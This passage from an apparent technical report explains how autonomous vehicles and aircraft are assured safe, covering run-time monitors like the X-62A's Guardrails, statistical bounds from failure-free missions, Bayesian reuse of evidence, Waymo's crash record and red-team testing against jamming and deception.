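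The team could therefore change the AI quickly. According to the U.S. Air Force, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, in a programme that led to dogfights between the AI and a crewed F-16 in 2023. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during those dogfights. That reflects well on the AI, but a flight that stays inside the limits hardly tests the protection. The safety trips also hand the aircraft to a person, which the survey vehicle cannot do.

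A more demanding test took place in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in which a pilot deliberately tried to force the X-62A past its limits. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup instead of switching abruptly:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable states. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn.

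In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. It also stayed out of forbidden airspace when the pilot repeatedly banked towards it. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Their model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands and left out wind, which affects the aircraft much as the current affects the survey vehicle.

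These flights are good evidence that a monitor can enforce a position or altitude limit when a person tries to break it. They are weaker evidence that it can do so with AI, because a trained planner might produce combinations of commands that a human would not. An earlier simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did test similar supervision of a neural network on a model of the X-62A. Singletary runs a company that develops such safety technology, so independent tests would be valuable.

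The Air Force carried out two further programmes on the X-62A in April 2026. HAVE HOLIDAYS tested rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user, but the Air Force's announcement, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for those rules. In HAVE HEAT, an AI agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights using live infrared data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. The live data made these flights more realistic than the aircraft's earlier AI flights, which, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), included no real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

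Uncrewed combat aircraft intended for service have progressed quickly too. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in 2025 (Losey, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*, 2025). In October 2026, Singsit described an F-22 taking tactical control of one in the air (*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, 2026). The next month, uncrewed combat aircraft flew in formation and practised long-range air combat using Shield AI's software (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). By 1 December another type, the YFQ-42A, had fired a missile at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026). These flights demonstrate what the aircraft can do, but they would provide evidence about run-time limits only if something had pushed an aircraft towards one.

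### Detecting the edge of the approved conditions

ASTM requires designers to ensure that a system operates only within its coverage. An operator can choose a suitable place and day, but conditions may change after launch. Suppose the survey vehicle turns for home at 2.2 kWh, as the cautious rule requires, and then meets a head current of 2 kilometres an hour, twice the envelope's maximum. Its energy use rises to 0.2 kWh per kilometre, and it runs out of power a kilometre short of home. The vehicle has to detect the stronger current before it reaches the turning point.

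Some of the necessary checks are simple. The input manager can reject readings that are out of range or out of date, and compare independent measurements. For example, if the propeller is turning normally but the vehicle's speed over the seabed has dropped by 2 kilometres an hour, either the current has strengthened or an instrument has failed. Either is a reason to turn back early. Without an instrument that measures speed over the seabed, this check is impossible, so the envelope has to be narrower.

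The monitor also has to detect when its backup would not work. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, if the aircraft is flying too slowly, or during aerial refuelling, but a pilot is still in charge in those cases. If an underwater vehicle merely turned its monitor off, the unproven planner would control it with no protection, so it needs a second backup that works with fewer instruments.

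The Department of Defense suggests that machine learning may help detect anomalous conditions that a simple threshold can't describe. A learned detector is as hard to verify as a learned planner, so one option is to let it send the vehicle home early but never let it cancel an alarm from the simpler monitor. A faulty detector could then end a mission needlessly, but it could not remove the verified monitor's protection.

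### When the backup is itself dangerous

Run-time assurance depends on a safe fallback, which a contested environment may not offer. If the survey vehicle surfaces, an opponent may see it. If it stops, it may be easier to capture, and if it goes home, it may lead the opponent to the ship that launched it. An aircraft circling while it waits for instructions is an easier target than one that stays on course.

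One reply is to provide several backups. ASTM allows this and suggests choosing the one with the lowest risk. In the energy example, the vehicle's reserve was too small to get it home against the current. If there were a second recovery point 8 kilometres away, also against the current, the vehicle could reach it using only 1.6 kWh. Or it could lie on the seabed until the current eased. If its electronics used 0.02 kWh an hour, it would still have 1.94 kWh after three hours, enough for the journey home in still water. Neither option requires it to surface on the way. But engineers have to verify each backup, and waiting works only if the tide forecast is right and nobody finds the vehicle.

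Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary at the same time. A system with separate monitors may avoid the ground first, as a pilot would, and cross the boundary while doing so. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Designers could treat exposure to an opponent as another limit in such a system if the vehicle could reliably estimate the opponent's position.

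Another option is a backup that continues the mission in a simpler way. The survey vehicle might drop all inspections and follow a fixed list of lanes. This avoids an unnecessary retreat when the planner is misbehaving, but it does not help when the battery is low. Commanders can also decide before launch how much risk to accept. Auto GCAS has a setting for pilots who need to fly low, which gives them smaller safety margins and therefore less protection. The operator of a survey vehicle might rather lose it than have it surface near an enemy ship.

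These replies work well for limits that depend mainly on physics. An engineer can show that the vehicle has enough charge for a second recovery point, whatever the opponent wants. But to choose the backup with the lowest risk when the risk comes from an opponent, the monitor has to estimate where the opponent is and what he will do. Engineers left that kind of judgement to the planner because they could not verify it. If every available backup might lead to capture, no state is recoverable with respect to capture, and the monitor cannot guarantee that the vehicle will avoid it. An opponent can also exploit a predictable backup, for example by keeping a boat near the vehicle until it gives up its survey, or by making its sensors report a boat that is not there.

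## How much a field record can prove

Proofs and run-time monitors deal with failures that engineers have anticipated. Once a system is in service, its operators can also count its failures, including those nobody foresaw. But a short run of successes is weak evidence that a system rarely fails, because a mediocre system would often produce the same run.

### Counting missions without a failure

Suppose the survey vehicle fails on a fraction $p$ of its missions, and the result of one mission has no bearing on the next. The chance that $n$ missions in a row all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean missions, the operator can work out which failure rate would have produced such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

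$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This rate is the 95 per cent upper limit. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 20 clean missions, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 14 per cent. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 clean missions, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Running 30-hour missions without breaks, one vehicle would need about a year for the first claim and more than a century for the second. If one mission fails, the operator needs 473 missions instead of 299 to support the 1 in 100 claim.

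The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below the limit. Under a weaker standard of 20 successful missions in a row, a vehicle that fails on 1 mission in 50 would pass about two-thirds of the time.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to road deaths, treating each mile as a mission. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars were 20 per cent better, allowing for some deaths, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion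 miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the injury rate was no worse would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound leaves out evidence from simulations of the vehicle and proofs about its software. Bayesian methods can include that evidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the missions begin, and updates it as results come in. When there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify the probability they assign to every possible failure rate.

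With *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor needs to specify only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version in which the assessor states how confident they are that the system meets some target. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

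Suppose simulations and proofs have made the survey vehicle's operator 90 per cent confident that it fails on at most 1 mission in 1,000. The operator wants to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 1,000. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 100, where clean missions take longest to rule it out. After $n$ clean missions, the confidence is

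$$C=\frac{0.9\times 0.999^n}{0.9\times 0.999^n+0.1\times 0.99^n}$$

This reaches 95 per cent after 83 missions, compared with 299 under the zero-failure bound. If the operator had started only 10 per cent confident, it would have taken 569 missions. Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread for road deaths. With 90 per cent prior confidence that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, it took 69 million miles without a death to show that the car was at least as safe as they are, compared with 476 million miles with 10 per cent prior confidence.

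The saving depends on the 90 per cent being justified. If the evidence justified only 50 per cent, the same 83 missions would support a confidence of only 68 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting figure on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later proved free of safety faults. That is reasonable for a simple safety monitor, because engineers have built many of them, but much harder for a planner that forms its own subgoals, because there are few earlier ones to compare it with.

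Under this method, a failure also adds more to the required mileage. The operator has stated 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets the target, but not by how much. In the worst case, all of that confidence was in the vehicle being nearly perfect. Such a vehicle would hardly ever fail, so one failure removes most of the confidence. For one claim about road deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with a single death on its record would need 3.9 billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts with all rates equally likely would need 1.15 billion.

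### The record of driverless cars

The largest civilian record belongs to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, on the same kinds of road, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The reductions differ a good deal by type of crash:

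| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Chance could not plausibly explain differences this large. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports that a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles found a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99. If the human rate is taken as exact, the newer count of 15 crashes narrows that interval to about 94 to 98. Serious crashes are rarer, so the interval is wider. Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction with an interval of roughly 85 to 99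 per cent.

The zero-failure bound helps interpret the figures for single cities. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the upper limit on its crash rate is about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is therefore too short to show, by itself, that the cars cause fewer serious injuries there than people do. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

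The comparison group includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so critics can reasonably object that a new car with a sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly fill the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used recent cars with driver-assistance features as a second benchmark. Waymo's injury claims were 90 per cent lower than for those cars, compared with 92 per cent lower than for all drivers.

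The crash rates for human drivers are also partly estimated. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

Waymo supplies the mileage and most of the analysis, so an outside check matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police were 68 per cent lower overall, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher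 than for people, though the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and counted only 22 per cent of the 736 they examined.

The study could not calculate rates for other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a December 2025 paper by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, said that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. The good results are therefore evidence only about Waymo's cars.

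### From manoeuvres to subgoals

Choosing a manoeuvre resembles choosing a subgoal in some ways. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) outlines typical driving software, which predicts what other road users will do, generates several possible manoeuvres and selects one, subject to run-time assurance. A driverless taxi decides whether to wait behind a van, go round it or take another street, much as the survey vehicle decides whether to wait for a ship to leave.

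But the taxi's passenger chooses the destination, and traffic law determines much of what is acceptable on the way. Most manoeuvres last seconds, so a bad one tends to show up quickly. If the survey vehicle spends an hour inspecting a worthless object, the harm may not appear until ten hours later, when it has too little charge for the last lanes. A Waymo car can also ask a remote human for help in unusual situations, so the record reflects the performance of both the car and its helpers. The 271 million miles are strong evidence that software can make frequent, short-lived choices well on familiar streets, but much weaker evidence that a machine would abandon a task at the right time.

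### Missions that are not alike

The bound of $3/n$ assumes that missions are independent trials. Suppose an operator launches ten survey vehicles at a time into the same bay on 30 different days. If failures depend mainly on the day's weather, the 300 missions amount to about 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

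Missions can also differ in difficulty. If 290 of 299 clean missions took place in calm water and 9 in strong currents, the upper limit on the failure rate in strong currents is 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Operators who avoid launching in strong currents will produce this kind of record unintentionally.

Driverless cars went through a similar shift. Scanlon and colleagues describe how Waymo first operated in parts of San Francisco where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After the commercial service opened, its cars spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate for the streets they used rose to over 30 per cent above the average. An analyst who ignored this would have mistaken the change of streets for a decline in the cars' driving. Waymo corrects for it by weighting by district, but the survey vehicle's operator has no equivalent record of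 how human crews fare in each patch of sea.

### After an update or a move

Developers update their software long before it completes 29,956 missions. The strict response is to restart the count after each update. The record of a survey vehicle that runs 24 missions a month and is updated monthly could then never support a claim that its failure rate is below about 12 per cent. Keeping the whole count is no better, because the update may have introduced a fault.

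Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old. The table continues the earlier examples, in which the old version has just reached 95 per cent confidence after 83 missions or 69 million miles.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean missions, survey vehicle | Further miles without a death, car |
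|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 24 | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | 218 | 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the operator began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its target, while the calculation assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. If the simulations and proofs also cover the new version, the operator can do better by using them directly. A very long clean record can even increase the testing that an update needs, because it suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, which makes it harder to be confident that the update is no worse.

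The same calculation applies to a new region. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and also has prior confidence in the car's summer performance. A thousand clean scenarios from winter could then replace about 120 from summer. More winter driving would add less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

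That doubt can be serious. The survey vehicle in the earlier sampling example failed on 8 in 10,000 missions, so it would complete 299 missions without a failure nearly four times out of five. But it failed on 8 per cent of missions in strong currents. If the operator moved it to a coast where 20 per cent of missions meet strong currents, it would fail on 1.6 per cent of its missions. Its failure rate would then exceed the 1 per cent limit that the clean record had supported, even though its software had not changed.

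Waymo's comparison combines all its software versions. Its mileage has grown quickly, so recent versions account for most of the miles, but the latest one always has a short record. To show that it matches the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, that version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo therefore uses other evidence to decide whether to release software, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. The comparison also covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a human driver in Denver, and was preparing its software for a new model of car.

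An update aimed at a known fault may also fail to remove it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the local school district had counted 24 violations by then. Waymo told The Independent that performance had improved materially since the update. That could still be true, since an update can make a fault rarer without ending it, but operators can't tell how much rarer without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update.

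### Failures that nobody counts

A crash count misses dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It could also have missed a fault that led Waymo cars into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight such cases between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The company updated its software on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. California has barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company has recalled more than 4,400 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

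If operators recognise only a fraction $r$ of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $3/(nr)$. An operator who notices half the survey vehicle's failures can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 2 per cent after 299 missions with no recognised failures. But operators can rarely know $r$, because they would have to count the failures nobody noticed. Crashes are easy to notice, but the only sign of a poor choice of subgoal may be a slightly smaller map. A mission that leaves no record is even harder to judge.

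Even a recorded failure may lack the detail that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's proposed manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that it failed, not how, an assessor might assume the worst about each entry to be careful. Salako and Muhammad show that this can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions about reliability.

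Classifying the failures takes judgement too. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened without it, usually in a simulator, including how other drivers might have reacted. The survey vehicle's early returns raise the same problem.

### Reliability growth curves

Developers usually repair what goes wrong, so failures should become rarer over time. Restarting the count after each update throws this trend away, whereas a *reliability growth curve* uses it. One common curve assumes that the total number of failures after $n$ missions is

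$$N(n)=a\,n^b$$

with $b$ below 1 if the system is improving. Suppose the survey vehicle fails 8 times in its first 100 missions and 16 times in its first 400. The curve that fits has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$. Its slope gives the current failure rate, which is 2 per cent after 400 missions, half the average over the whole record. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to 1 per cent after 1,600.

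Such forecasts help a team plan its testing. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth curves to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, occasions when a human test driver takes over from the software, but they argue against using the curves to decide whether a car is safe. That decision concerns the latest version, which may be worse than the one before it even when the overall trend is downward. If the newest update tripled the failure rate, the curve would still predict a decline until the extra failures occurred.

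Disengagements are a poor measure of danger. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a hazard. As the software improves, they may trust it more and watch it less closely, so the count can fall partly because supervision got worse.

Changes in reporting can also create a trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million autonomous miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But IIHS notes that a 2025 federal rule change ended the requirement to report many minor scrapes, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect the narrower requirement.

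Zhao and colleagues think growth curves are better used to set the prior in conservative Bayesian inference. The trend would supply the starting confidence in a new version, and clean missions by that version would have to confirm it. This works only if predictions made from a curve with 99 per cent confidence come true about 99 per cent of the time, and researchers have rarely checked growth curves at that level.

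## Testing under jamming, deception and lost contact

A system's field record helps predict its performance on future missions only if conditions stay broadly similar, and an opponent will try to change them. The Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook that an enemy can disrupt, block or falsify the data links that autonomous systems often rely on, and can mislead a machine-learning component with small but clever changes to its inputs. The department adds that there are few proven methods for testing how well a system detects and handles such attacks by itself.

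### Murk, silence and false signals

An autonomous system's information can become unreliable in three ways, each requiring different tests. *Natural degradation* comes from murky water, bad weather or worn parts. In *denial*, an opponent blocks a sensor or communications link, for example by jamming it. In *deception*, the opponent sends the system false signals or places decoys where its sensors will detect them.

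Natural degradation mainly affects the observe stage of the decision cycle, although a worn propeller also affects how the vehicle acts. Suppose the survey vehicle's sonar normally reaches 100 metres to each side, so lanes 200 metres apart leave no gaps. If sediment in the water cuts the range to 70 metres, the twenty lanes map only 14 square kilometres instead of 20, with gaps between them. Closing the gaps would take 29 lanes at an hour each, leaving one hour for everything else. The vehicle should probably choose to map a smaller area without gaps. If it calculates coverage from its track rather than from the sonar data, it will continue with the original plan and wrongly report a complete map.

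Testers can worsen the sonar in steps and record the point at which the vehicle changes its plan. Nobody chooses sea conditions to exploit the vehicle's weaknesses, so testers can also use weather records and the sampling methods described earlier. Or they can run tests somewhere with bad conditions. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* describes a February demonstration in the Arctic, a proof of concept meant to show that the connected systems could function in a Norwegian winter.

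Denial also takes away observations, and it can block the decide stage if the system needs permission to act. The software can usually detect that a signal is missing, but not why. If the survey vehicle surfaces and receives no satellite position, waves may be washing over its antenna, the antenna may be broken, or someone may be jamming the signal. Waiting makes sense if waves are the cause, but it is pointless if the antenna is broken, and it leaves the vehicle exposed near an opponent if there is a jammer. Testers therefore need to produce the same loss of signal from different causes and check whether the vehicle's choice is tolerable in every case.

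Testers also need to vary when the signal fails and for how long. Under one of the earlier requirements, the vehicle must not start a lane while its estimated position error is above 50 metres. If the error is 60 metres and every attempt to get a position fix fails, the vehicle could keep trying without breaking that rule. At 20 minutes an attempt, ten attempts would use more than three of its ten spare hours. Testers should also restore the signal, because old instructions from the operator may then arrive after circumstances have changed.

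Deception affects the orient stage. The sensors may work perfectly, but the software forms a false belief and picks the subgoal the opponent wants, such as spending an hour on a decoy. The goal-reasoning cycle starts from a discrepancy, and a good deception may not produce one. The vehicle's records are therefore poor evidence about whether someone fooled it. Testers have to know the truth, such as which objects are decoys, and compare it with the decision log. They can then determine how long the false belief lasted, which subgoals it led to, and whether the vehicle could still get home.

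A vehicle can also reject too many genuine sonar contacts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 contacts are decoys, and the software flags 90 per cent of the decoys and 5 per cent of the genuine contacts as false. It flags 9 decoys and about 50 genuine contacts, so roughly 85 per cent of the contacts it flags are real. If the vehicle ignores them, it may surface under a ship. A test that used only decoys would show the 90 per cent detection rate but miss the false alarms.

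### What a test range leaves out

Jamming a drone's navigation can also affect aircraft and other users nearby. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that policies of the Pentagon and the federal aviation and communications regulators require American testers to get approval for any test that interferes with satellite navigation or communications. Most small commercial firms have no access to suitable test space.

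Testers can avoid some of the restrictions by keeping the interference indoors or inside the machine, but each method leaves something out.

| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Altering data inside the software | Decisions based on missing or false readings | The receiver and antenna |
| Feeding signals to the receiver by cable | The receiver's reaction | The antenna |
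| Transmitting in a shielded chamber | The antenna and receiver together | Travel, terrain and weather |
| Transmitting on an approved range | The whole vehicle on the move | Anything that testers may not broadcast |

Secrecy limits what testers can reproduce even when they have permission to transmit. The Department of Defense points out that opponents conceal their capabilities and tactics and mislead observers, so intelligence about them is always uncertain. Testers who know a method an opponent uses may not want to try it outdoors, where others could record the signal, or share it with a company that lacks clearance. They may therefore test against an older or milder threat than the system will meet in service.

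Live tests are also expensive, so teams fix basic faults in simulation first, Janes reports. The Department of Defense lists further costs for testing under hostile conditions, including the staff and equipment needed to play the opponent, and wear on the systems under test. It also says that existing test ranges suit older kinds of systems and lack software for evaluating autonomous behaviour.

Safety precautions also limit what testers can learn. A vehicle with a wrong position estimate may head towards the observers, so testers want an independent way to stop it. If they use a radio link for this, they cannot jam that link during the test. If they stop the vehicle early, they will not find out whether it would have detected the error.

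The results of even a realistic test become outdated, because an opponent who sees the system in service can change his jammers or decoys. A vehicle that passed every test may fail months later with the same software. The Department of Defense therefore recommends continuing to test systems after fielding, in realistic conditions and against teams that try to make them fail.

### Why an average success rate is not enough

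Suppose an opponent has 20 ways to interfere with the survey vehicle. The vehicle completes its mission against 19 but always fails against the other. If testers pick among the 20 at random, they will measure a success rate of about 95 per cent. But an opponent who discovers the weakness will use that method every time, and the success rate will fall to zero.

Let $s(a)$ be the chance that a mission succeeds against method $a$, and let $p(a)$ be how often the testers use that method. Random testing estimates the average, but an opponent can bring about the minimum:

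$$\bar s=\sum_{a\in A} p(a)\,s(a) \qquad\qquad s_{\min}=\min_{a\in A} s(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of methods available to the opponent. Running more random missions estimates the average more precisely, but the missions may never include the worst method. Thirty random missions have a 21 per cent chance of missing it.

Weaknesses that depend on timing are harder to find. Running 299 random missions without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 100. But if a weakness shows up in only one random mission in 1,000, a test of that length would miss it about 74 per cent of the time. An opponent who learned the timing might cause the failure on every mission.

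Any vehicle fails worst-case testing against an opponent with unlimited means, so testers have to limit $A$ to what a plausible opponent could know and has the resources to do. Adaptive stress testing, the search method described earlier, favours failures that need only likely disturbances. Against an opponent, the resources needed to cause a disturbance matter more than its likelihood, because he will deliberately cause an unlikely event if doing so takes few resources. The average remains useful because it describes how the vehicle performs before anyone finds the weakness, and it distinguishes a generally poor system from a good one with a single flaw.

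Choosing at random can improve a vehicle's worst case. Suppose the vehicle has two recovery points and the opponent has one boat. If the vehicle always returns to the same point, the boat can wait there and catch it every time. If it picks either point with equal probability, the boat catches it only half the time. But random choice also makes the vehicle harder to test, because the same situation has two acceptable outcomes and testers need many repeats to check that the choice is unpredictable.

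### Teams that act as the opponent

Testers usually look for the worst case with a *red team*, a group whose job is to make the system fail. The Department of Defense recommends repeated rounds of varied attacks, which the testers adapt as they learn more about the system, and simulated opponents controlled by AI. A red team for the survey vehicle might proceed like this:

1. Agree on what the opponent has and knows, for example two boats, a few decoys and a year of watching the vehicle from outside.
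2. Search the simulator for situations in which a small change by the opponent leads the vehicle to a worse subgoal.
3. Try the most promising ones on a range, and use the decision logs to find out why they worked.
4. Let the developers repair the software, then attack the new version with both old and new methods.

The department also advises testers to check defences in layers. A defence that works only when every other defence works adds little protection, so testers might, for instance, switch off the vehicle's check for false position fixes and see whether its energy monitor still gets it home.

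The lowest vehicle success rate a red team finds may still be above the true worst case, because a cleverer team might push it lower. The result is hard to interpret unless the team reports its effort. Failing to defeat the vehicle in a week without seeing its software is much weaker evidence of robustness than failing in six months with full access. The Department of Defense cautions that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. Testers who trained alongside the developers may share their assumptions, so it helps to include outsiders.

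### Trials with interference and trials with freedom

In recent field trials, the machines with the most freedom to choose have generally faced the least reported interference. In late June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, ran a four-day trial in Alaska with plenty of interference. Five companies tested drones and radios against simulated electronic-warfare systems that tried to jam their navigation and control links. Albon reports that most of the firms' systems had never flown outside a laboratory. The systems struggled at first to track targets and follow their routes, but several improved by the end.

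The trial mainly tested sensing, navigation and communications, because a drone has little choice about its goals when it is holding a target or following a route. It did not test whether a drone would choose a sensible new goal after losing its route. DIU officials wanted to see whether the companies could respond to a failure and return with something better the next day. This is useful to test, but improvement against the same jammers over four days is weak evidence of how the drones would perform against different ones.

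Some of the failures came from jamming and others from immature technology. Testers can separate the two by flying the same routes with the jammers switched off. Suppose a drone completes 12 of 20 flights without jamming and 5 of 20 with it. If the testers had flown only with jamming, they might blame it for all 15 failures, although about 8 would probably have happened anyway. Holding more trials of this kind will depend partly on getting permission. DIU has set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, whose early work includes identifying the policy hurdles.

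The Pentagon's 2026 Gauntlet competitions, which DIU also oversees, were much larger. They help the department decide which cheap attack drones to buy. The qualifying round for the second Gauntlet was on 8–19 June at Camp Grayling, Michigan, according to Soldier Systems (2026). In the main event at Fort Carson, Colorado, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 kinds of drone from 19 companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The two mission areas were deep strike and close-quarters battle. All 11 models that officials evaluated at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10.

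The drones probably improved, but these two figures may not count the same thing. A model that fell short on half its flights would still have a 97 per cent chance of reaching 15 kilometres at least once in five attempts. Military operators also flew the missions, so the results depend on the people as well as the drones. Officials announced distances and rankings, which do not show how performance changed under jamming or deception, or whether any drone could choose a suitable subgoal by itself.

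Ground vehicles had more freedom in a trial that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent four vehicles to investigate. In *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, Campbell and Slayton (2026) describe how the lead vehicle climbed a hill, spotted a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two others advanced in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human had to approve any attack, as *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware) also reports.

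The driving software came from a programme called RACER. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* reports that it can drive off-road without satellite positioning or detailed maps, so jamming satellite navigation should affect it less. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes years of testing with the Army and Marine Corps. There is much less evidence for the team's tactical behaviour. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), describes the test as the first attempt to connect satellite images to ground operations at this level.

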